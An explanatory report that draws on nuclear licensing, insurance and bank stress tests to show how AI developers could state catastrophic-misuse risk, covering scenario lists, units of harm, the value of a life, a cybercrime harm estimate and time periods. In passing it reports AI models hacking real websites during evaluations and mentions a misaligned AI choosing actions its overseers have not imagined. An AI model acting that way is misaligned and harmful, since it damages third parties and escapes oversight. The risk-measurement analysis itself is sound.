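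Nuclear regulators use design-basis accidents, which are accidents that a plant must be designed to withstand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires companies to analyze a sudden break in the largest pipe of the reactor's cooling system, and to assume that another safety component fails at the same time. The company reports calculated results such as the peak temperature of the metal around the fuel, which must stay below 2,200°F. The commission set that limit in the 1970s and kept it for decades.

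| Field | Who sets the scenarios | How often they change | What firms report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's insurance market | The market's central body | Regular review, with a specification for 2026 | Estimated losses for each scenario |
| US bank stress tests | Federal Reserve | Every year | Loan and investment data, from which the supervisor calculates losses |
| EU bank stress tests | European authorities | Every two years | Losses and remaining capital |
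| Nuclear licensing | National regulator | Rarely, sometimes after decades | Calculations showing that the plant stays within safety limits |

Firms in these fields report what would happen if the scenario occurred, and mostly estimate its probability separately. Insurers use catastrophe models for that, and nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment. A reference scenario for AI has to support estimates of both probability and consequences, with much less data. AI also has no body with the authority of a central bank to choose the list of scenarios. The EU AI Office could perhaps choose one for companies that have signed the Code of Practice, but a list that every large developer uses would need wider agreement.

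### What a fixed list misses

Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, designers and regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks. The accident began with a small leak through a valve that had stuck open, and operators made it worse by misreading the situation. A list of reference scenarios can likewise focus attention on the risks it includes and leave people unprepared for those nobody thought of.

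Murray and colleagues admit that their selection favors historically common attacks. They mention a possible exception, an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with AI-powered worms, but thought such novel attacks were probably a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. Within that period, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked real websites during evaluations. The harm was small, so this doesn't show that Murray and colleagues were wrong about the share of risk, but none of their nine scenarios has an AI system as the attacker.

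Gaps can occur inside a scenario too. Suppose an attacker can try two independent routes into a network, which work 30% and 20% of the time. At least one works with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. Modelers usually add a "leak" term for routes they haven't thought of. A 10% leak would raise the total to 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity.

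Developers can also prepare for the scenarios on a published list. A company might train its model to refuse every request that resembles a listed scenario, and do little about others. This would reduce the risk from the listed scenarios, so it isn't simply cheating, but readers would be misled if they took the low risk estimate as typical of the company's safeguards.

Evaluators could keep some scenarios secret, give them to all developers at once, and publish them afterward. If a company's safeguards fail on 1% of attempts in the listed scenarios and on 10% in the hidden ones, the gap shows how far it has tuned its safeguards to the list. A recent exercise in British insurance was partly similar. LMA (2026), the association that represents firms in the Lloyd's market, reported that the insurance supervisor had sent scenario events to companies over three weeks in May. But the exercise was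 meant as a "fire drill" and tested how insurers respond rather than how well they estimate. Hidden AI scenarios would also have to be kept out of training data, since developers train on large amounts of public text.

Lists also go out of date. After 2001, the US regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac ran a stress test that it had published in detail, but it did not update the test's underlying estimates during the housing boom. Both companies still met the test's requirements in 2008, shortly before the government had to take them over.

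AI is changing quickly. Murray and colleagues report that the best models' scores on Cybench rose from about 20% to 60% within 2025. Their method allows for progress by estimating the risk at several levels of ability, up to a perfect score, but the benchmarks can't distinguish between models beyond that level. Rising ability also undermines the choice of scenarios. The team left out attacks on critical infrastructure by amateurs because they were unrealistic, but a good enough model might make them realistic.

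Regular revision would keep the shared scenarios current. Insurers are doing this now. In January 2026 a panel at the LMA (2026) reviewed work on new Lloyd's scenarios, including a limited war in the South China Sea and a "doom loop" in credit markets. For AI, a yearly review seems like the minimum, with an earlier one whenever a benchmark stops distinguishing between models. But each revision makes it harder to compare this year's estimate with last year's, which was part of the problem with Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low." Developers can avoid this by estimating risk for both the old and new lists of scenarios in the year of the change.

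### Writing new scenarios

Carpenter and colleagues at Harvard propose a standing process for adding scenarios. One team writes detailed stories of catastrophes, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each story is and how much damage it would do. An organizer publishes the story and the updated total before the next round begins. In one example, a lone terrorist uses an AI model to prepare an attack on New York subway passengers. About 5,000 people ride in the affected cars, and the underwriters would have to estimate how many of them would die.

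The aim is to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Each round moves an event out of the last group. The running estimate is the sum, over observed and imagined events, of

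expected yearly loss = (events per year) × (average loss per event)

If an analyst who never speculates still notices each imagined danger with probability π, they will on average miss a fraction 1 − π of the dangers' total expected loss. For example, an imagined attack expected once every 1,000 years that would kill 5,000 people contributes 5 deaths a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of it misses 4 of those deaths on average.

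This shows that speculation improves the estimate if the underwriters' numbers are right on average. Nobody can check them against events that haven't happened, and Carpenter and colleagues have not run a trial. They suggest that trying the process is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

Separating the scenario writers from the underwriters is probably the most useful part of the proposal. Writers have reasons to be dramatic, and a vivid story can seem likelier than it is. Independent underwriters can give a frightening story a probability close to zero. If they share the writers' fears, one inflated estimate can push the total past the level at which a regulator would step in, particularly in the early rounds.

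Estimates for different scenarios can be added only if the events don't overlap. Adding estimates for two versions of the same subway attack would count some deaths twice. Publishing every scenario could help malicious people, or a misaligned AI system that chooses actions its overseers haven't imagined. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, although this makes it harder for experts to pool what they know.

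### Stating what the list leaves out

Even a good process will leave some risk outside the list, so a developer should publish a coverage statement estimating the share of total risk that the listed scenarios account for. SaferAI's method doesn't provide one. Murray and colleagues wanted a "total risk" figure to compare with a company's tolerance, but found that credible estimates required so much detail that they had to give up breadth.

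Developer A could estimate roughly how much of the risk the list covers by comparing its overall estimate of 0.2%, which includes unlisted attacks, with the total for the listed scenarios. If its estimates for the listed biological scenarios add up to 0.15%, the list covers about 75% of the probability, and the remaining 0.05% comes from attacks that aren't on the list.

The weakness is that people struggle to judge possibilities they aren't shown. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with a catch-all branch for other problems. When they removed several major causes, people raised the share for "other problems" far too little. A's staff could make the same mistake, so someone who hasn't seen the list should make the overall judgment.

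Another way to check whether the list is complete is to add new scenarios and see how much the total risk estimate grows. If several rounds of speculation add almost nothing, rather than a tenth each time, the list is probably close to complete for the dangers that people can imagine.

The statement should also specify what the coverage percentage is a share of. A list might cover 75% of the probability of an attack but only 10% of the expected deaths, because the attacks left out are the deadliest. Developer B reports expected deaths, so it should give the second share. If its 0.8 added deaths a year came from scenarios that cover 80% of the expected deaths its model adds, the full figure would be 1.0. With coverage of 40%, it would be 2.0. A developer that can't choose between those figures should publish both, with its reasons for thinking the true figure is between them.

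## Choosing the unit of harm

Two developers who agree on the event and the scenarios can still rank the same models in opposite orders if they count harm differently. Suppose one model helps amateurs and adds a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 people, while another helps experts and adds a 0.01% yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000. The first model is 100 times as likely to contribute to a deadly attack, but the second adds ten times as many expected deaths per year (1 versus 0.1). If the developers count only attacks that kill more than 100 people, the first model adds no risk.

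Developers have three main units to choose from.

| Unit | Formula | What readers can't see | Decisions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceedance probability | Chance that at least one event kills more than n people in a stated period | How deadly events above n could be, and all harm below n | Enforcing a limit, planning for emergencies |
| Expected fatalities | Sum over all events of (frequency per year × average deaths) | Whether the deaths come from frequent small events or a rare disaster | Choosing between safeguards, adding up risks |
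| Monetized harm | Expected deaths × price per death + other expected losses in dollars | How much of the total is deaths, and at what price | Weighing harm against cost, insurance, cybercrime |

### What each unit is good for

An exceedance probability suits a decision that depends on a limit. Murray and colleagues give the example of US aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Emergency planners also need this unit. If a city's hospitals can treat 500 poisoning victims at once, its officials need the probability of a larger attack, which an average doesn't give. The weakness is that with a threshold of 100 deaths, an attack that kills 99 people isn't counted, and one that kills a million counts the same as one that kills 101.

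Expected fatalities are more useful for choosing between safeguards, because a developer can add them across scenarios and see which measure prevents the most deaths for its cost. US regulators use a similar average when they license rocket launches. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists their limits as powers of ten, including 10⁻⁴ expected casualties per launch for the public as a whole. A launch with a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring one person would just meet that limit, as would one with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of injuring 100.

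The two units are mathematically related. If F(n) is the yearly frequency of events that kill more than n people, then

expected deaths per year = F(0) + F(1) + F(2) + …

Expected fatalities equal the sum of F(n), the frequency of events that kill more than n people, over every n from 0 upward. An event that kills three people adds its frequency to this sum three times, at n = 0, 1 and 2. Readers can therefore calculate a developer's estimate of expected fatalities if it publishes F(n) for every threshold, but not if it publishes only F(100), which is one term of a very long sum.

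Monetized harm makes most sense when few people die and most of the damage is financial. In SaferAI's study of nine cyberattacks, Barrett and colleagues estimate that one ransomware scenario causes about $102 million of damage a year, by multiplying 10 criminal groups by 200 attacks each per year, a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million of damage per success. Analysts can also check monetary estimates against financial records. The same inputs imply that each group collects about $2.1 million a year in ransom, or $210,000 per member before costs. Barrett and colleagues found that plausible, though low compared with what prosecutors say one leading ransomware figure extorted.

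An estimate can use all three units. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a 2025 report by Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers a hypothetical model that lets an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates synthesize viruses as complex as influenza. It estimates that, if a study of realistic attack planning also showed significant results, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. It equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage.

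Because he gives all three figures, readers can work out assumptions that they couldn't get from any one of them. If the 10,000 deaths correspond to the increase of half a percentage point, the average epidemic kills about 2 million people. The price per death is $12 million. Someone who thinks a lone attacker would more likely cause an epidemic that kills 20,000 people can divide the second and third figures by 100 and keep the first.

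### Developer A's missing death toll

A hypothetical Developer A estimates a 0.2% chance over two years of an attack that kills over 100 people, or about 0.1% a year. To convert this into expected fatalities, the developer needs a severity distribution, which gives the relative likelihood of attacks of different sizes. There have been too few mass-casualty biological attacks to fit one reliably, so the developer has to assume the distribution's shape.

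One simple assumption is that the chance of an attack killing more than N people falls as 1/N, so that attacks ten times as deadly are ten times as rare. Suppose also that no attack kills more than a million people. The average death toll of an attack above the threshold is then

100 × ln(1,000,000 ÷ 100) ≈ 921 deaths

and A's estimate comes to 0.001 × 921, or 0.92 expected deaths a year.

Another assumption is that the chance falls as 1 over the square root of N, so that attacks ten times as deadly are only about three times as rare. With the same cap, the average is

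√(100 × 1,000,000) = 10,000 deaths

and the estimate comes to 10 expected deaths a year. A's published probability is the same in both cases.

The gap comes almost entirely from the rarest attacks. Under the 1/N assumption, each tenfold band of severity, from 100 to 1,000 deaths up to 100,000 to a million, contributes about 230 deaths to the average. Under the square-root assumption, attacks that kill more than 100,000 people are about 2% of all attacks but cause 69% of the expected deaths. The median death toll is similar in both cases, about 200 under 1/N and 390 under the square root, so a handful of past attacks would do little to show which assumption is right.

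The cap matters too, as these averages show. All three rows assume the same 0.1% a year.

| Deadliest possible attack | Expected deaths a year, 1/N | Expected deaths a year, 1/√N |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| 1 million deaths | 0.92 | 10 |
| 8 billion deaths | 1.8 | 894 |

Raising the cap from a million deaths to the whole world population doubles the estimate under the 1/N assumption and multiplies it by almost 90 under the square-root assumption. The estimate also depends on how analysts treat attacks above the cap. The figures here exclude them and rescale the remaining probabilities to compensate. If A instead treated every larger attack as killing exactly a million people, the average would be 1,021 under the 1/N assumption and 19,900 under the square-root assumption, and the latter is almost double the figure here. A developer that converts a probability into expected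 deaths should publish the shape of the distribution, the cap and how it treats attacks above the cap, so that other analysts can reproduce the result.

Developer B reports 0.8 added deaths a year, slightly below A's 0.92 and far below A's 10. The comparison isn't fair yet, because A's figure covers all attacks in a world with its model, while B's covers only added deaths.

### The case for stating limits in deaths or dollars

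Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies should set limits on risk, in shared units such as expected deaths or dollars, as well as on model abilities. A limit on abilities has no obvious connection to how many people get hurt, which is what the public cares about. Shared units also let a company compare different dangers and put its effort where it prevents the most harm. If one team's safeguard would prevent 2 expected deaths a year and another's would prevent 0.01 for the same money, the choice is fairly easy, whereas with only capability thresholds it would depend on which team argued better.

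Koessler and colleagues' argument supports common units but allows more than one. Their leading example is a limit on how much a model may raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage, which is an exceedance probability with a threshold in dollars. They also observe that regulators in other industries mostly set limits for pairs of probability and severity. Writers nonetheless sometimes cite the paper as a case for expected harm in particular, as Anterola and colleagues do when they adopt expected harm as their basic measure for misuse.

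They concede that risk thresholds are harder to evaluate reliably than capability thresholds. For now, they recommend that a company define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

Industry makes the same objection more strongly. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) accepts that limits on likelihood and harm link risk most directly to its effect on society, but calls them "currently challenging to implement." Aviation regulators can set a maximum failure rate per flight hour because they have records of many flights, but nobody has comparable data on AI.

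In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report a similar worry from a meeting of experts in Oxford. They want to sort AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with required safeguards for each tier, but would use described scenarios instead where the error bars are unacceptably large. They think cyberattacks suit numerical estimates, since companies already report incidents and small attacks will probably come before large ones. They think loss of control suits such estimates poorly because the possible outcomes vary so much, and that damage to fundamental rights may never fit a numerical scale. Their example tiers also pair a probability with a severity rather than giving an average harm. For instance, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable.

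Estimates of deaths are very uncertain, but the reliability objection applies to the alternatives as well. A company that sets a capability threshold has implicitly guessed how much harm follows from crossing it. Stating that guess in deaths at least lets others see that it might be wrong by a factor of 100.

Another objection to expected deaths is that they treat one accident that kills 1,000 people as equal to 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Many people think the single accident is worse, an aversion that Koessler and colleagues discuss. A regulator could allow for it by raising each death toll to a power above 1. With a power of 1.2, chosen here for illustration, an accident that kills 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths. But the adjusted figure would no longer be a forecast of deaths, and readers who disagree with the power couldn't easily remove it. It seems better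 for a developer to publish unadjusted expected deaths beside exceedance probabilities, so that readers can apply their own aversion.

Tiny probabilities of enormous harm can also dominate expected fatalities. A 1 in 1,000,000 yearly chance of killing 8 billion people adds 8,000 expected deaths a year, far more than Developer B's 0.8. Some readers will think extinction should count this way. Others will say that nobody can tell 1 in 1,000,000 from 1 in 1,000,000,000, so the total depends mostly on a guess. Reports can serve both groups by listing expected deaths from such events on a separate line.

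### What a death costs in US regulation

A developer needs a price per death to combine deaths and property damage in one total. Governments already use one, called the value of a statistical life. It is the total that a group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. Economists estimate it largely from how much people pay for small reductions in risk or accept for small increases.

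Suppose a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death pays $1,420 a year more than a similar safe job. Among 10,000 workers in the riskier job, the extra risk would cause one death a year on average, and the workers would together receive an extra $14.2 million a year. The value of a statistical life is then $14.2 million, which is the workers' total extra pay for each accepting a small risk, not an amount that any of them agreed to die for.

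That is also the current US figure. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department uses this figure to judge whether a regulation or a safety investment is worth its cost. In 1993 the figure was $2.5 million, according to the department's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008).

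Inflation explains some of the increase, and rising incomes explain some of the rest, because richer people will pay more to avoid the same risk. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* assumes an income elasticity of 1.0, so a 10% rise in real income raises the value by 10%.

The value also varies between countries for the same reason. In 2012 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recommended a base value of $3 million for its members, with a range of $1.5 million to $4.5 million, all in 2005 dollars. British officials use roughly £2 million. For a country with a tenth of US income, an elasticity of 1.0 would give $1.4 million, while the elasticity of 1.5 that some economists prefer for poorer countries would give about $450,000.

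Valuing lives differently by country is awkward for an estimate of global risk. An attack that kills 100 people would count as $1.4 billion in harm in the United States and $140 million in the poorer country, so a company with a $1 billion limit would tolerate the second attack but not the first. A developer could avoid this by using the same value for every life. The choice of value would still be contestable, but the total wouldn't depend on where the victims lived.

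Governments also disagree about whether some lives should count for more. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value children's lives at twice the adult figure, but it withdrew that guidance in February 2026. The withdrawal notice (Federal Register, 2026) quotes the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who saw "no sound rationale" for the approach.

### Pricing mass death

The value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks to individuals, not catastrophes. A worker who accepts $1,420 to take on a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would probably refuse $7.1 million to take on a 50% risk, though the price per unit of risk is the same. Most people also couldn't pay anything like $7.1 million to avoid a 50% risk. As the risk grows, the gap widens between the amount people would accept and the amount they could pay, so no single price applies.

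Valuing deaths in dollars works even less well when the number of deaths is large. At $14.2 million each, a million deaths come to $14.2 trillion, about half of what the US economy produces in a year. Eight billion deaths come to about $114 quadrillion, roughly a thousand years of the world's output. Nobody could pay that much, so the total can't represent what people are willing to pay. It also leaves out losses that appear only at scale, such as the collapse of a government or a hospital system, and the generations who would never be born.

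The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling objected in *Priceless* (2004) to putting prices on life and health, even for ordinary regulation. Their objection is stronger for AI, because the victims of an AI-assisted attack would not have agreed to the risk or been paid for it, unlike the workers in the wage studies.

Defenders such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reply that officials can't avoid setting a price, because every decision about how much to spend on safety implies one. Richard Posner, a judge, went further in his 2004 book *Catastrophe* and put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which he meant as a low estimate. Multiplying today's population by the American value per life gives nearly 200 times as much. Defenders could fairly say that even Posner's figure would justify far more spending on prevention than leaving the cell blank does.

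Legislators have also implicitly put a dollar value on each person harmed, probably without intending to. California's SB 53 sets alternative thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage, which implies $20 million a person. The first version of New York's RAISE Act set them at 100 people and $1 billion, which implied $10 million. OpenAI defines severe harm as "thousands" of people or "hundreds of billions" of dollars, which implies about $100 million at the lowest readings, 2,000 people and $200 billion.

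These prices matter when a developer converts all harm into dollars and compares the total with a legal threshold. At $14.2 million per death, 60 deaths come to $852 million, which is below the $1 billion threshold even though 60 deaths would exceed the law's threshold for casualties. A developer that reports only the dollar figure could describe such an attack as below the catastrophic level.

### A dollar estimate for cybercrime

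In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues published the fullest attempt so far to estimate the harm from frontier AI misuse in dollars. They estimate how much extra cybercrime a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would cause under different release conditions. For each kind of attack, they multiply attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success, much as SaferAI does. They do this with and without the model, and the difference is the AI-enabled harm.

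Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that global cybercrime without AI costs $500 billion a year. The figure comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and data on security spending. Their 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total includes what victims spend on defense but excludes stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. The FBI received reports of only $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, but Anterola and colleagues treat this as a lower bound because many victims never report their losses.

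They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack in five tiers, from low-skill criminals (AT1) to states (AT5). For stolen passwords, the baseline is 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, or $80 billion a year. They assume the model leads to 20% more attempts, 12% of which succeed. The added harm is 0.20 × 80 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion a year.

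| Attacker tier | Harm without AI | Added harm, model open to the public |
|---|---|---|
| AT1: password theft, simple malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| AT2: email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
| AT3: ransomware and data theft at large firms | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| AT4: unknown software flaws, supply-chain attacks | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
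| AT5: infrastructure and national-scale attacks | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The success rate for AT3 comes from a test in which models attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, so Anterola and colleagues use 60%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10, and using that rate instead gives a total of about $55.9 billion.

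A model that never completed the attack would still have an estimate of about $49.9 billion, because nearly three-quarters of the headline result comes from phishing, fraud and simple malware, and the test score doesn't affect those rows. A developer could use this calculation to compare release conditions, but it would be much less useful for comparing models with different abilities.

Anterola and colleagues adjust for release conditions by applying multipliers to the public-access figure. Each multiplier is the product of four fractions (how many attackers get access, how much ability the released version keeps, how fast attackers can use it, and how often monitoring misses them), plus an allowance for leaks.

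| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm per year | With a baseline of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
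| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted customers is 0.001 for amateurs and 0.09 for states, because a state can pose as a legitimate business. To bring the harm from a Mythos-level model below a benchmark of $1 billion a year, a company would have to cut attackers' exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. Anterola and colleagues suggest this as a target for auditors and don't claim that any company has reached it.

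They say most of the inputs are their own illustrative guesses. They chose the ten rows to add up to $500 billion, so the dominance of simple attacks is an assumption. The multipliers have no source. The totals are single figures, although the method calls for simulated ranges. They advise against using the numbers for release decisions until someone independent has validated them.

Their estimate leaves out defenders who use AI, so it could be too high. If AI helped defenders prevent 75% of the added harm in the two lowest tiers, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. If it prevented all of it, the total would be $18.25 billion. They also estimate the success rate for AT3 a second way, by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage, which gives 8.4% instead of 60%. They leave this sevenfold gap as an open question. Using the lower rate would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

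Other simplifications could make the estimate too low. Fully autonomous attacks could run at machine speed and add far more than 20% to the number of attempts. Anterola and colleagues also apply the improved success rates only to the extra attempts. If the criminals who already carry out the attacks in AT1 to AT3 improved equally, the same inputs would imply another $96.5 billion a year, for a total of about $164 billion.

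Their most confident conclusion is that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion a year in cybercrime losses. This holds across the whole range for the baseline, and even with the FBI's reported losses as the baseline, which would give about $2.3 billion. The conclusion will be hard to check against real events, because an increase of $67.9 billion is about 14% of a baseline that researchers know only to within a factor of ten. Cybercrime statistics might never show it.

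### Why the same authors count casualties for biology

For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues use the same product but measure damage in casualties. They consider casualties the natural unit for this kind of harm, and SB 53 already sets a threshold in numbers of people, so they can compare their estimate with it directly. Converting to dollars would add a disputed price per death without making the estimate more accurate. Anyone who wants a dollar figure can apply the value of a statistical life afterward.

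However, they don't produce a casualty estimate, because they found the evidence too thin to assign values to the number of attempts or the harm per attack. They say the main missing input is expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage.

Keeping separate units postpones the question of which danger is larger. Righetti's hypothetical biological scenario comes to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, and the cyber estimate for a public model is $67.9 billion. If each death is valued at $14.2 million, the biological risk is about twice as large. At the OECD's $3 million, it is less than half as large. The two risks are equal at about $6.8 million a death, well within the range governments use. The estimates concern different hypothetical models, so this isn't a real ranking, but a company dividing a safety budget between biology and cybercrime would face the same problem.

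### What Developers A and B should publish

A developer can report harm in more than one unit. Ziosi and colleagues point out that risk management requires comparable scales but not a single value, and they warn against "premature closure around simplified risk scores." They also found little specific guidance on how to present several values clearly.

A reasonable minimum is to report the probability of exceeding each of several harm thresholds, expected fatalities with the underlying severity distribution, and economic losses on a separate line. If a developer also combines deaths and economic losses into a dollar total, it should state the dollar value it assigned to each death beside that total. The figures available so far for the invented developers are below.

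| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of an attack killing over 100 people | 0.1% | Not stated; at most 0.8 percentage points added |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.92 or 10, depending on the severity distribution | 0.8 added |
| Deaths in dollars, at $14.2 million each | $13 million or $142 million | $11 million |
| Other economic losses | Not stated | Not stated |

B would have to get its missing probability from the calculation behind its average. For example, if half of its 0.8 deaths came from attacks that kill about 4,000 people each, its model would add a 0.01% yearly chance of an attack on that scale.

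## Stating the period, the models and the use covered

Readers can't interpret a probability of 0.2% without knowing the period it covers. At 0.2% per day, the event will more likely than not happen within a year, whereas 0.2% per century is a yearly chance of about 1 in 50,000. Readers also need to know which models the figure covers and how people use them, because both can change within months.

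### Converting between periods

The simplest conversion assumes a constant rate, which means that the event is as likely in one month as in any other. If the probability over t years is p, the probability over T years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(T/t)

The hypothetical Developer A estimates a 0.2% chance over two years, which converts to 0.1% over one year and 1 − 0.998⁵, or about 1%, over ten. Scaling in proportion to time gives almost the same answers for probabilities this small, but not for larger ones. A 30% chance over two years becomes 83% over ten, whereas multiplying by five would give 150%.

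Rates and probabilities differ because a rate counts events and a probability can't exceed 100%. An event that happens twice a year on average has a rate of 2 and an 86% chance of happening at least once in a given year. Rates are easier to work with because they can be added across periods. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a 1% monthly rate of catastrophe, which adds up to 12% over a year and gives a probability of about 11%.

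Expected deaths add up in the same way. Developer B's 0.8 added deaths a year would be 1.6 over two years and 8 over ten, if the rate held.

### When the rate changes

The yearly rate probably won't stay constant. Even a model that never changes can become more dangerous as attackers learn to use it, or less dangerous as its developer improves the filters around it. The table shows what A's estimate of 0.2% over two years would imply if the yearly rate halved, stayed constant or doubled each year.

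| Yearly rate | Chance in the first year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 0.13% | 0.27% |
| Stays constant | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| Doubles every year | 0.07% | 49% |

The one-year figures differ by a factor of two, and the ten-year figures by a factor of more than 180. It is unreasonable to expect a single model's risk to keep doubling for a decade, but the risk from a whole industry might grow quickly for several years. Converting A's figure to one year is therefore fairly safe, but a ten-year conversion is mostly a guess about how the risk will change.

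Risk can also be concentrated near the end of a period. In one of Gan's scenarios, meant as an illustration and not an estimate, AI companies take 18 months to go from automating their own engineering to building systems that outperform every human scientist, with a 75% chance of catastrophe in that time. About three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. The rate averages roughly 2.3% a month for the first 15 months and 35% a month after that. A developer that estimated the early rate correctly but assumed it would continue would put the chance of catastrophe over the 18 months at 34%.

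### Per year, per release, by a date or per use

Developers can give a risk estimate for four kinds of period or quantity. The examples assume that A's two years start in January 2027 and that its users have a billion conversations with the model each year.

| Basis | Developer A's figure | Suits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 0.1% a year | Comparing companies, setting limits | Hides changes during the year |
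| Deployment | 0.05% if A replaces the model after six months | Deciding whether to release a model | Shrinks if a company releases models more often |
| Until a fixed date | 0.2% by the end of 2028 | Planning, forecasting tournaments | Shrinks as the date approaches |
| Unit of use | 1 in a trillion conversations | Accidents that could happen in any session | Makes a large total look tiny |

The per-deployment basis works for rocket launches because a launch is over within minutes, but a model might stay on the market for four months or four years. If A released a new model every six months, each would carry a 0.05% risk, but the public would still face a 0.1% risk each year.

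Fixed end dates mislead readers in a similar way. If A repeats its estimate in July 2027 and nothing else has changed, the chance of an attack by the end of 2028 falls from 0.2% to 0.15%, because only 18 months remain. Readers could take the drop as a sign of better safeguards. Reporting the chance over the next 12 months each time avoids this.

Per-use figures suit accidents better than attacks. If an AI agent has a small chance of damaging a computer system each time it runs, twice as many runs should cause about twice as much damage. But the risk of a biological attack depends on how many people want to carry one out, so a million extra requests for cooking recipes don't add to it.

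A per-use figure also needs a description of the use. After Anthropic disclosed three website hacks by its models, Rep. Casar's office sent a follow-up letter asking which period, models and types of evaluation the company's review of 141,006 runs had covered. Dividing the runs by the three incidents gives about one incident per 47,000 runs. If only a tenth of those runs had internet access, the rate among them would be about one in 4,700, the more useful figure for anyone planning similar tests.

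For most purposes, the calendar year is the best default if the developer gives the start and end dates. Per-deployment and per-use figures are useful additions if the developer also gives the length of the deployment or the amount of use, so that readers can convert them to annual figures.

### The reactor-year

Nuclear engineers state the risk of an accident per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. Fifty reactors running for 20 years make up 1,000 reactor-years. The unit lets engineers pool experience from many plants, since severe accidents are too rare for any single plant to have a useful record. It also lets a regulator hold a company with one reactor and a company with 20 to the same standard. In the United States, the usual benchmark is at most one accident that damages the reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years.

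Readers need both this figure and the number of reactors to work out how often to expect an accident. The world has about 440 reactors. If each one exactly met the American benchmark, there would be 0.044 accidents a year, or one every 23 years.

Adding up a fleet's risk can also hide accidents with a common cause. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Counting the meltdowns at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima gives one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. But a single tsunami caused all three at Fukushima, and treating them as one gives one accident per 6,700 reactor-years.

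AI developers could use a "model-year" in the same way, but it would be a much weaker unit. Large power reactors are reasonably alike, while one AI model may have 1,000 vetted customers and another 100 million anonymous ones, so their model-years aren't comparable. A developer that uses the unit should also report the number of users and the type of access.

Risks from different AI models can also have a common cause. If several models share a weakness, such as filters that the same trick can bypass, its discovery could make them all more dangerous in the same week.

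### One model, one company or the whole industry

Which models an estimate should cover depends on who will use it. A company deciding whether to release a model needs an estimate for that version. A regulator checking the company against a limit needs one for everything the company runs, and a government preparing for an attack needs one for all developers together.

Anthropic's published risk estimates differ in what they cover. Its April 2026 update rated the alignment risk of a single model, Mythos Preview. Its February 2026 report assessed "Anthropic's activities as a whole," including models it runs only internally. Anthropic also considered how much risk the industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. This hypothetical figure could be far from the real total if other developers are more or less careful than Anthropic.

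Even a company-wide report can contain narrower claims. METR noted that the February conclusion about automated research, which covered models only up to Opus 4.6, didn't cover Mythos Preview. Within two months of the conclusion's publication, Anthropic had publicly described a stronger model than any it covered.

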